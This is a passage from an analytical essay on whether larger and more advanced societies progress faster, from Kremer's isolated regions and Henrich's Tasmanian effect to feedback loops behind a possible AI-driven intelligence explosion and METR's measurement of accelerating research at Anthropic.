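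### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer tested whether larger populations cause faster progress by comparing regions that had been cut off from one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the oceans and flooded the land bridges between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, which almost ended contact between them. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and therefore the most people, should have progressed fastest.

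By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Jared Diamond's *Discover* article "Ten Thousand Years of Solitude", which Kremer cites, describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history.

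Four inhabited regions can be ordered in 24 ways, so the chance of getting this order by luck is 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but large regions had other advantages besides more inventors. A bigger landmass usually has more wild species that people can domesticate. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, whereas the Americas had few large animals suitable for farm work. More than half of Australia gets under 30 centimetres of rain a year. Larger regions could therefore have progressed faster because they had better crops and livestock. *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization* (Chu and Xu, 2024) finds that countries with better prehistoric conditions for farming adopted it earlier, and that earlier adoption is associated with more industry today.

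Tasmania is the best case for Kremer here, because most of it has a more hospitable climate than most of Australia but its people had simpler technology. The evidence from his partly isolated cases is more mixed. Britain got farming and metalworking from immigrants after the sea separated it from Europe, as he would expect. He also counts ancient Japan as technologically backward, but its hunter-gatherers were among the first people in the world to make pottery.

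Kremer also predicted each region's population density, since better technology leads to a larger population in a Malthusian economy. He adjusted the model to match the Old World and then calculated the densities of the other three regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
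| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer's prediction for population density in the Americas is about a sixth of the actual figure. To match the Old World, he also had to make growth respond about six times as strongly to population as it does in his regression on world data. He attributes some of this to his crude assumptions, such as that land is equally good everywhere.

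The model does better on Australia and Tasmania, but only because it predicts almost no progress in either. It predicts that Australia's population was about 10% denser than Tasmania's by 1500. With α at 2/3, Australia would need only about 3% better technology to reach that density, and the real difference in tools was far larger. Either Australians invented much more than the model predicts, or Tasmanians lost some of the technology they had. Kremer's model doesn't include technological losses, though he notes in passing that Tasmanians once made bone tools and stopped.

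### How a small population could lose skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed how isolation could cause such losses. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Australians across the strait had almost all of those plus hundreds of specialised tools, including nets, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. At one Tasmanian site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the island.

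In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to produce one of those few. The result is:

**change in average skill = spread × (0.577 + ln N) − loss**

"Loss" is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and "spread" is how much copies vary. Maintaining a skill takes about 620 learners if loss is seven times spread, and about 1,670 if it is eight times. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and subtracts children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise the skill, which leaves about 800 learners. They could keep the easier skill but would slowly lose the harder one. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) calls this the Tasmanian effect.

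If the model is right, population has a weaker effect than in Kremer's model, because skill depends on the logarithm of the number of learners. With a million learners and a loss eight times the spread, doubling the number of learners speeds up improvement by only 11%, whereas doubling the population in Kremer's simple model doubles the growth rate of technology. Small groups could therefore be at a severe disadvantage even if adding people to large ones made little difference.

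One rival explanation is that Tasmanians didn't need the missing tools in their cool coastal climate. Henrich answers with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, seal nets, barbed harpoons and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups on the South American mainland. This is a good reply to the general argument from climate, but one comparison can't show that population size made the difference.

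*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) raises a more damaging objection to Henrich's model, which predicts that harder skills are lost before easier ones. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

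Henrich himself describes most of the missing tools as things Tasmanians "lost, or never developed". If they never developed them, Tasmania is still evidence that a small isolated population progresses slowly. The evidence that Tasmanian technology regressed is much weaker. Even the end of fishing about 3,800 years ago is uncertain, because the older fish bones may have come from seals' stomachs.

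Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that people copy the best performer. In small societies, children learn many skills from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, group size would have no effect. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply that Henrich's original paper had covered this. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, skills improve or decay more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain them doesn't change. They cite Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn most things from their parents but learn elephant hunting from great hunters. Their reply answers this objection but doesn't explain the bone points.

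### Counting tools in larger samples

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 types of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 types.

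Contact with other societies also mattered. The science writer Matt Ridley contrasts Yap, which traded widely and had 43 types of tool, with the remote Santa Cruz group, which had almost as many people but only 24 types.

The effect is modest. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many types of tool, or about 24% more for each doubling of population. Tool counts measure a society's level of technology, not how fast it was progressing. A higher count implies a higher average rate of progress only if the islands started with similar toolkits at similar dates.

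*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding groups on several continents. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. Rainfall and temperature, which the researchers used to measure the risk of running out of food, didn't explain this variation. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, also led by Mark Collard, found an effect of climate and plant productivity but not of population size.

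Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other cause. Only two supported the population theory. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative results used the same or very similar data, and that one came from a study with no statistical test. They also argue that the hunter-gatherer studies counted the wrong populations. Those studies treat the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California as separate societies, though the three groups traded with one another and used the same shell money. If ideas spread across the region, the number of people in each community shouldn't predict its tools.

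Collard and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because they used the same kind of population estimate for farmers and still found an effect. But some of the farming groups were far larger than any hunter-gatherer group, which makes an effect easier to detect. Collard and colleagues themselves suggest that population may begin to matter only above about 12,000 people. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still describes the evidence as conflicting and notes that the theory may work better for food producers than for foragers.

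Larger societies also have more specialists. A village of fifty can't support a full-time blacksmith, who can master techniques that a farmer who occasionally repairs tools never could. Vaesen and colleagues treat specialisation as a rival explanation that neither positive study ruled out. This matters more for whether Henrich's copying model is correct than for whether size speeds up progress, since specialisation is one of the ways size could help.

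### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments can fix a group's size and isolate it from other groups. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and others with 366 male students. The students were shown how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made them in groups of 2 to 16. The net was harder to make but earned more. Members could see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

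*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. But *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi) also found an advantage for larger groups, using jigsaw puzzles and 80 participants.

A paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) gave the opposite result. Planes improved over successive generations when participants saw one earlier participant's plane, but not when they saw two or four, even though they then had better designs to choose from. The extra designs may have overwhelmed their working memory.

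These experiments show that group size can affect how well people preserve and improve a skill. Whether a larger group helps or hurts depends on the task. The experiments can't show how much group size mattered in history, because a student has about an hour to learn to make a net, while a forager had years of practice and relatives who depended on the catch.

### Whether an early lead lasted

Kremer's theory predicts that local population matters much less for societies in contact, because each can borrow from the others. His appendix gives population figures for Europe, China and India over 16 periods between 200 BC and 1800. The largest of the three grew fastest in six periods, compared with about five expected by chance, and slowest in eight. The figures are rough, since they come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, but they show no sign that the largest society had an advantage over its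 neighbours.

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which farming, transport, communication, industrial and military technologies people had in the territory of each modern country in 1000 BC, around AD 1 and in 1500. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and technology in 1500 predicted income today. The link with modern income was stronger when they matched each country with the technology of its current population's ancestors, using the ancestors of immigrants for the United States, for example.

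A society can keep its lead without progressing faster. If one society is twice as advanced as another and both improve by 0.1% a year, the first is still twice as advanced a thousand years later. The more advanced society progresses faster in proportional terms only if the ratio grows. Comin and colleagues' index can't measure that ratio, because it records what share of a fixed list of technologies a society had. The link between 1500 and today also partly reflects conquest, since societies with ocean-going ships and guns took land from those without them.

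Leads often disappeared, too. Mesopotamia and Egypt were far ahead of northern Europe in 1000 BC and far behind it by 1900. Ola Olsson and Christopher Paik found a similar reversal within Europe and the Middle East, where the regions that took up farming earliest are poorer today. Chu and Xu found that early farmers industrialised more across countries worldwide, but this doesn't imply that the first farmers in each region kept their lead.

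*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, 2011) tested whether better technology led to more people or higher incomes before industrialization, using data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because dense populations might also have led to better technology, the study used differences in technology that came from how early a region had taken up farming, which depended partly on the wild plants and animals available thousands of years before. Better technology led to much denser populations but had no clear effect on income per person.

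This result supports the Malthusian half of Kremer's loop. It also explains why we can't infer much about ancient societies' technology by comparing their incomes. But the population data come from the same atlas, and the income data come from Maddison, who often assumed that early incomes were close to subsistence. The finding about density is therefore more convincing than the finding about income.

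### Advanced societies that stalled

The strongest evidence against a simple link between being advanced and progressing fast is that some societies led the world and then stopped progressing. Under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, China had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and a large iron industry that burned coal. According to Kremer's appendix, its population grew from 66 million in 1000 to 105 million in 1100, or 0.46% a year, while Europe's grew by 0.20% a year. But in the next century China's growth fell to 0.09% a year, and then the Mongol conquests helped reduce its population from 115 million to 86 million.

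Invasion explains much of this, since Jurchen armies took northern China in the 1120s, long before the Mongols arrived. But invasion doesn't explain why later dynasties, with many more people, had no industrial revolution in the five centuries after the Mongols left. The historian Mark Elvin suggested that labour had become so cheap and farming so efficient that machines weren't worth building, which would mean that a large population slowed progress.

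Rome also had a large population, good roads and a vast trading area, but few major inventions for its size. According to the atlas, Europe's population fell from 36 million in AD 200 to 26 million in 600. Lead pollution in Greenland's ice, largely from silver smelting, is independent evidence of decline. It peaked in the first two centuries AD and then fell for hundreds of years.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences". In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), he argues that many societies before 1800 had bursts of growth in population, trade and invention that lasted for generations. His cases include the Dutch Golden Age and eighteenth-century China under the Qing. Each burst levelled off, and he thinks Britain's would have done the same if its people hadn't learned to apply science to engines. If he is right, such bursts began fairly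 often, and historians need to explain why Britain's continued.

In Chu and Xu's model, a society can get stuck permanently. People take up farming, and later industry, only when the population is large enough. Industry requires a fixed amount of labour, whatever the size of the society. If it requires a million workers, that is a tenth of a workforce of 10 million but a hundredth of a workforce of 100 million. Population grows only while people produce enough food to raise more than one child per adult, so it can stop short of the size needed for the next stage. Larger societies are therefore more likely to advance, but a society whose population stops growing just below the threshold never does.

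The model explains why progress need not continue, though not why China stalled while a much smaller Britain industrialised. A low threshold for Britain, perhaps because of cheap coal, could explain the difference, but in that case something other than population decided the outcome.

Kremer's theory is about the world as a whole, so stalled societies are less of a problem for it. Song inventions survived the dynasty, and printing, gunpowder and the compass were all in use in Europe a few centuries later. People elsewhere could build on them even while progress in China was slow.

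### Morris's index and its ceilings

The historian Ian Morris has tried to put such rises and falls on a single scale. His index of social development, from *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) and *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), scores the most developed regions of East and West from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. It combines four measures: energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to wage war, and information technology. The world's highest level of each measure in 2000 counts as 250 points, so the maximum for that year is 1,000. The West scored 906 and the East 565.

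On Morris's index of social development, Rome reached about 43 points in the first century AD and Song China reached nearly the same score around 1100, but both then fell back. Morris concludes that farming societies had a hard ceiling at about that level, because they got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. The West passed it in the eighteenth century and then rose far above it by burning fossil fuels. He also finds a lower ceiling, at about 24 points, which the states of the eastern Mediterranean reached before they collapsed around 1200 BC.

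Rome and Song China peak at almost the same score mainly because Morris's rough estimates of energy use and city size are similar for both, so the match is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. About 34 of Rome's 43 points come from his estimate of energy use, and about 9 come from assuming that the city had a million inhabitants. War and information technology contribute almost nothing before 1800, since the scale measures them against nuclear weapons and computers.

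Still, the leading societies of 1500 were at most modestly ahead of Rome overall. They had guns and better ships and books, but their cities in the West were smaller and their sources of energy were similar. For about 1,500 years, being the most advanced society on Earth brought no lasting rise in the rate of progress.

Morris nevertheless expects a transformation. He calculated that if the West's score kept rising at its twentieth-century pace, it would reach about 5,000 around 2100, gaining four times as many points in a century as in all of history so far. Like Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress, this is an amount of change, not a growth rate. Steady growth of 1.7% a year would take the score from 906 to 5,000 in a century.

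Morris's case for an intelligence explosion relies more on evolution than on the index. In the podcast interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, he compares machine intelligence to a new species and points out that larger-brained apes repeatedly replaced smaller-brained ones. He accepts that growth in rich economies seems to be slowing, but thinks the new technologies haven't yet had their effect. He expects humanity either to change beyond recognition or to destroy itself, most likely in a nuclear war, and dismisses a future in which people stay much as they are but own better machines.

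Morris describes history as a rising line with large swings around it. Later collapses were sharper than earlier ones, but recovery was faster because some regions always escaped. He also says the world is moving from thousands of separate local experiments towards a single global one. That weakens his reason for optimism, since a global economic collapse would leave no unaffected region to help the others recover.

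His comparison with apes may be right, but the index can't support it, because people had the same kind of brain throughout the period the index covers. Whether machines will replace people as *Homo sapiens* replaced other species depends on the machines' abilities and goals.

### Copying and leading in modern times

The fastest-growing countries today are usually poor or middle-income, which seems to contradict the claim that advanced societies progress faster. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1991* calculated that output per person took 58 years to double in Britain from 1780, 47 years in the United States from 1839, and 11 years in South Korea from 1966. South Korea could grow that fast because it used machines, crops and management methods that other countries had spent two centuries developing.

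Those figures show how valuable existing knowledge is to people who don't yet use it, not how quickly anyone produces new knowledge. The relevant comparison for that is between the frontier economies of different periods. The economist Paul Romer compared them in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), using Maddison's figures for output per hour of work.

| Leading economy | Period | Growth in output per hour |
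|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% a year |
| Britain | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| Britain | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

The succession of leading countries, from the Netherlands to Britain to the United States, is the best modern evidence that more advanced societies progress faster. Each leader began with more knowledge than the one before and grew faster. Each was also larger, with about 2 million people in the Netherlands in 1700, 10 million in Britain in 1800 and 63 million in the United States in 1890.

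The Netherlands was the most productive economy in the world for most of a century without becoming any more productive. Britain then overtook it, and the United States overtook Britain. If an advantage in knowledge reliably produced faster growth, leaders wouldn't keep losing their lead. Population size doesn't explain which countries led either, since China had some 160 million people in 1700 and wasn't the leader. American output per hour has also grown more slowly on average since 1979 than it did before, even though the country now has more people and far more knowledge.

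### What size, knowledge and institutions explain

Population size explains the most about a society's progress when its people can't learn from outsiders. The technological differences between Tasmania, Australia and the Old World are too large to dismiss, and evidence from the Pacific islands supports the same conclusion. Once societies exchange ideas, the population of any one of them explains little about its progress, as Kremer's theory predicts.

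Existing knowledge clearly helps societies that borrow it. The evidence that it helps the most advanced society find new ideas is much weaker, since Rome, Song China and the Netherlands all knew more than their rivals when their progress stalled. These cases count against a large negative β in the ideas equation, which would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. They are compatible with a β of zero or above if the people looking for ideas also became fewer or less effective.

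Differences in institutions are the most plausible explanation for why connected societies with similar knowledge diverge. North and South Korea shared a language, a culture and much of the same technology in 1945, and by South Korean estimates income per person is now about thirty times higher in the South. Much of that gap reflects how well each country used ideas from elsewhere, so the gap is better evidence about copying than about invention.

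In the equation, institutions affect δ, which Kremer treats as constant. He accepts that differences in research productivity can outweigh differences in population between countries or over a few centuries, but he expects them to average out over many thousands of years. They may have done so for foragers and early farmers, but industrial growth began only once, and one case can't show how much of it was due to the size of the world's population and how much to British institutions.

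## Whether the feedback carries over from people to AI

Better technology stopped producing proportionally more inventors when richer families chose to have fewer children. AI could restore that link in two ways, neither of which depends on birth rates. A company that earns more can buy more computers to run AI workers, and researchers who make AI software more efficient can run more of them on the computers they already have.

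### A loop through software

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip. Doubling A then doubles the research workforce, so L equals k·A, where k depends on the number of chips. The ideas equation becomes:

**growth rate of A = δ · (k·A)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)**

As software improves, its growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β. Each improvement speeds up research by supplying more AI researchers, but also slows it down by using up an easy discovery. Buying more chips raises k and makes progress faster, but doesn't change this condition.

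Researchers often write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The table compares those values with λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly what Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. In both cases the first doubling of A takes a year.

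| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 9.2 months | 4 years |
| Third | 7.0 months | 16 years |
| Fourth | 5.3 months | 64 years |

With the software values, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, and A would become infinite after just over four years. The same loop soon fades with the economy-wide values, even though AI does all the research.

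A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio of the two exponents, r, matters more than their size. Halving both leaves r unchanged, so growth still accelerates, but each doubling then takes only about 13% less time than the last.

The software loop is harder to sustain than the farming loop because its condition is stricter than the Malthusian one, λ/(1−α) > β. When land's share of output was a third, a 1% improvement in technology fed about 3% more people, so growth could accelerate with β up to three times λ. A 1% improvement in software makes it possible to run only 1% more AI workers. But each round of the software loop could be far quicker, because a developer can put a better program to work almost immediately, while a child took well over a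 decade to become a useful farmer.

### A loop through the whole economy

The software loop leaves factories, farms and power stations as they are. A second loop would expand all of them. If AI and robots could do every job, including building more computers and robots, output could buy workers again:

**output = A · K^α**

Here A is technology in general, K is the number of machines, and 1−α is the share of output that goes to things nobody can manufacture, such as land and minerals. This is Kremer's equation with machines in place of people. If the economy reinvests a constant share of its output, the number of machines grows until output per machine falls back to its earlier level, much as the number of farmers grew until income fell back to subsistence. Growth therefore accelerates under the same condition as in the Malthusian case, λ/(1−α) > β.

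If land and minerals account for a tenth of output, growth accelerates as long as β is below ten times λ. Even the β of about 3 for the American economy would meet that condition. So if ideas are getting much harder to find, the software loop is more doubtful than the economic one, provided machines can do every job. Each round of the economic loop would take longer, because mines and chip factories take years to build.

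Part of this feedback already operates inside AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the next models. This can happen while AI's effect on national output is still small.

The two loops can also work together. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues provide the mathematics for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which treats the economy as a network of feedbacks. Cunningham and colleagues use their method to write the condition as a sum:

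**software loop + chips and data for training + chips for research > 1**

Each term measures how strongly an improvement in AI feeds back into further improvement by that route. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the other two add up to 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single route could sustain the acceleration alone.

### Davidson's report on explosive growth

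Davidson had made the economic case earlier in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy doubles in about 2.6 years.

He draws his mechanism from history. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises it as a loop in which more ideas led to more people, who then produced more ideas. In the new loop, AI systems would take the place of people. He also uses past speed-ups as evidence that today's growth rate isn't a permanent ceiling. But he doesn't simply extend the historical curve to the present, because he accepts that the old loop stopped when birth rates fell.

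Someone who distrusts every population estimate before 1500 can still reach his conclusion from standard growth models. Economists built these models to explain the steady growth of the past century, but they can also produce explosive growth once machines replace workers throughout the economy. This argument requires accepting the models far outside the conditions they were built for, though, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that machines replace workers completely.

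In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found three reasons to expect growth to become about ten times faster. AI workers would let the economy expand all its inputs together while ideas also improved, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and automating many jobs in a short period would itself greatly raise output.

They then considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth by themselves, but were less sure about regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. This seems fair, since even if each objection would probably fail, there could still be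 a good chance that at least one of the nine succeeds.

### Estimates for research and software

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar forecast without relying on the λ > β condition. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. If human labour grew by 5% a year, AI's would grow by about 2,500% a year, or 26-fold.

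Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work and AI does 1, and that human work grows 5% a year while AI work grows 26-fold. After one year, people do 105 units and AI does 26, so the total has grown by 30%. After two years, people do 110 and AI does 676, so the total has grown sixfold in the second year, even though neither growth rate has changed. Hanson's sum of growth modes relies on the same arithmetic.

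Growth that fast would matter even if ideas were hard to find. In the ideas equation, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L, the research workforce. If β were three times λ and the workforce kept growing 26-fold a year, technology would eventually triple every year.

But the workforce would have to keep growing at that pace, and much of the current growth comes from spending. The paper estimates that the computing power in the largest training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, that better algorithms add a factor of 3, and that improvements after the main training run add perhaps another factor of 3. Companies can't increase spending on chips several-fold a year for long without running short of money or electricity. After that, the λ > β condition matters, because more of the growth would have to come from software.

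The most direct estimates of r for software come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, made its own estimates in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central r of about 1.2. Their range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes values below 1, at which progress fades. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

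All the central estimates are above 1, which supports the case for an explosion, but they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Full automation would enlarge the research workforce far beyond anything in the data. A λ that held while laboratories grew from dozens of people to thousands may not hold for millions of AI workers.

A large number of mediocre AI researchers might also be unable to replace a small number of excellent ones, though the equation treats the two as equal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, accepts that equations like this describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence,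 but regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than making it cheaper.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Economists' most common objection is probably that progress depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which also sets out the conditions under which automation could make growth explode.

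Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do the tasks that fill 90 of them. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so research could become at most ten times faster. Making the AI a thousand times cheaper wouldn't change that. If AI could do the tasks that fill 99 of the days, the limit would be a hundredfold speedup.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied how automation has contributed to American growth and used the results to model the coming decades. Growth in their model speeds up, but slowly, because output still depends on "weak links", the tasks that people still do and that improve little from year to year. Similarly, farming's productivity gains now barely affect total growth in rich economies.

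Cunningham and colleagues show how the same problem could stop the software loop. If training a model needs two processes, each taking half the computing power, and AI improves only the second, then making the second ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, and no further improvement could cut it by more than half. Progress would be fast at first and then stall. They expect spurts like this because AI is more useful where it can check its work easily, such as in making code run faster, than in designing new kinds of model.

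The usual reply is that the list of tasks AI can't do keeps getting shorter. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. In the 100-day example, each task that AI takes over raises the limit, and the last few raise it most. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that automation could produce an explosion despite bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware.

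This reply is stronger for AI research than for the whole economy. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, and a tenfold limit would still allow years of progress in months. Elsewhere in the economy, much of the work is physical, is restricted by regulation, or is something customers want a person to do. Still, some research tasks remain hard to automate. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, so Jones and Tonetti, who rely on past automation, and their critics, who rely on recent AI progress, are both guessing about an unfamiliar case.

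### Experiments, data and time

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that research effort depends equally on workers and on experiments:

**research effort = L^0.5 · E^0.5**

Here E is the computing power available for experiments. If E is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%. The loop then sustains itself only if λ/2 > β, which requires an r above 2. If Ho and Whitfill's r describes workers and experiments together, all their central estimates fall short of that threshold. The limit would be stricter if ideas were useless without large experiments, because extra workers would then add nothing without more computing power.

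The answer depends partly on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might help them do this better. More efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the effective supply of experiments rose in proportion to A, as the workforce does, the condition would again be λ > β.

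This objection to the software loop is more serious than weak links, because it would apply even if AI could do every research task. The economic loop can get around it by building more chips, but only as fast as construction allows.

A shortage of data could also slow AI progress. On current trends, the supply of text on the Internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI research has the same advantage, since developers can test whether a proposed change improves a model. But checking an answer in biology can take weeks in a laboratory. The feedback loop might therefore continue in software while AI's abilities in other subjects lag behind.

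Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a distinction between narrow and broad abilities. AI that became extremely good at improving AI software could accelerate its own development without accelerating the economy. This gap did not arise for the farmers Kremer describes, because the technology that fed more inventors also made up most of the economy.

The last bottleneck is time. A better AI can't do research until it has been trained, and a large training run can take three months or more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it changes the mathematics a great deal.

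If an AI system starts with a capability of 1 and each round of research adds the square of its current capability, it reaches 1 + 1 = 2 after one round, then 2 + 4 = 6, then 42, then 1,806. If every round takes three months, capability rises 1,806-fold in a year, but it never becomes infinite because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. If the equation instead had improvements feed back continuously, capability would reach infinity after three months.

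Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is. He thinks this is very unlikely, because training a model or building a chip factory must always take some time. If the loop works, he expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces human researchers and shortens each generation, then settle at a fast exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

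Li and colleagues also find that any fixed delay in putting new models to use prevents infinite growth. When they let discoveries arrive at random times, the date of an explosion becomes uncertain, but the condition r > 1 stays the same.

These results are evidence against a literal singularity, which few people expect, but only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, since an 1,806-fold improvement in a year would be one. They also show that the hyperbola that economists fitted to population is a poor guide to how an AI explosion would end.

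### METR's measurement at Anthropic

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, so if the feedback loop is strong, it should be visible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, look for it inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

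Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump followed by progress at the old pace could explain the public models alone, but doesn't fit the unreleased ones.

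An index score is also a slightly awkward measure of acceleration. Ord notes that computers' chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. If each point on the capabilities index likewise stands for a fixed percentage improvement, METR's result means that the growth rate in the ideas equation has roughly doubled. If later points stand for larger or smaller improvements than earlier ones, the growth rate has changed by some other factor.

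METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures and suggested that these models were driving it. A new method like this could speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research.

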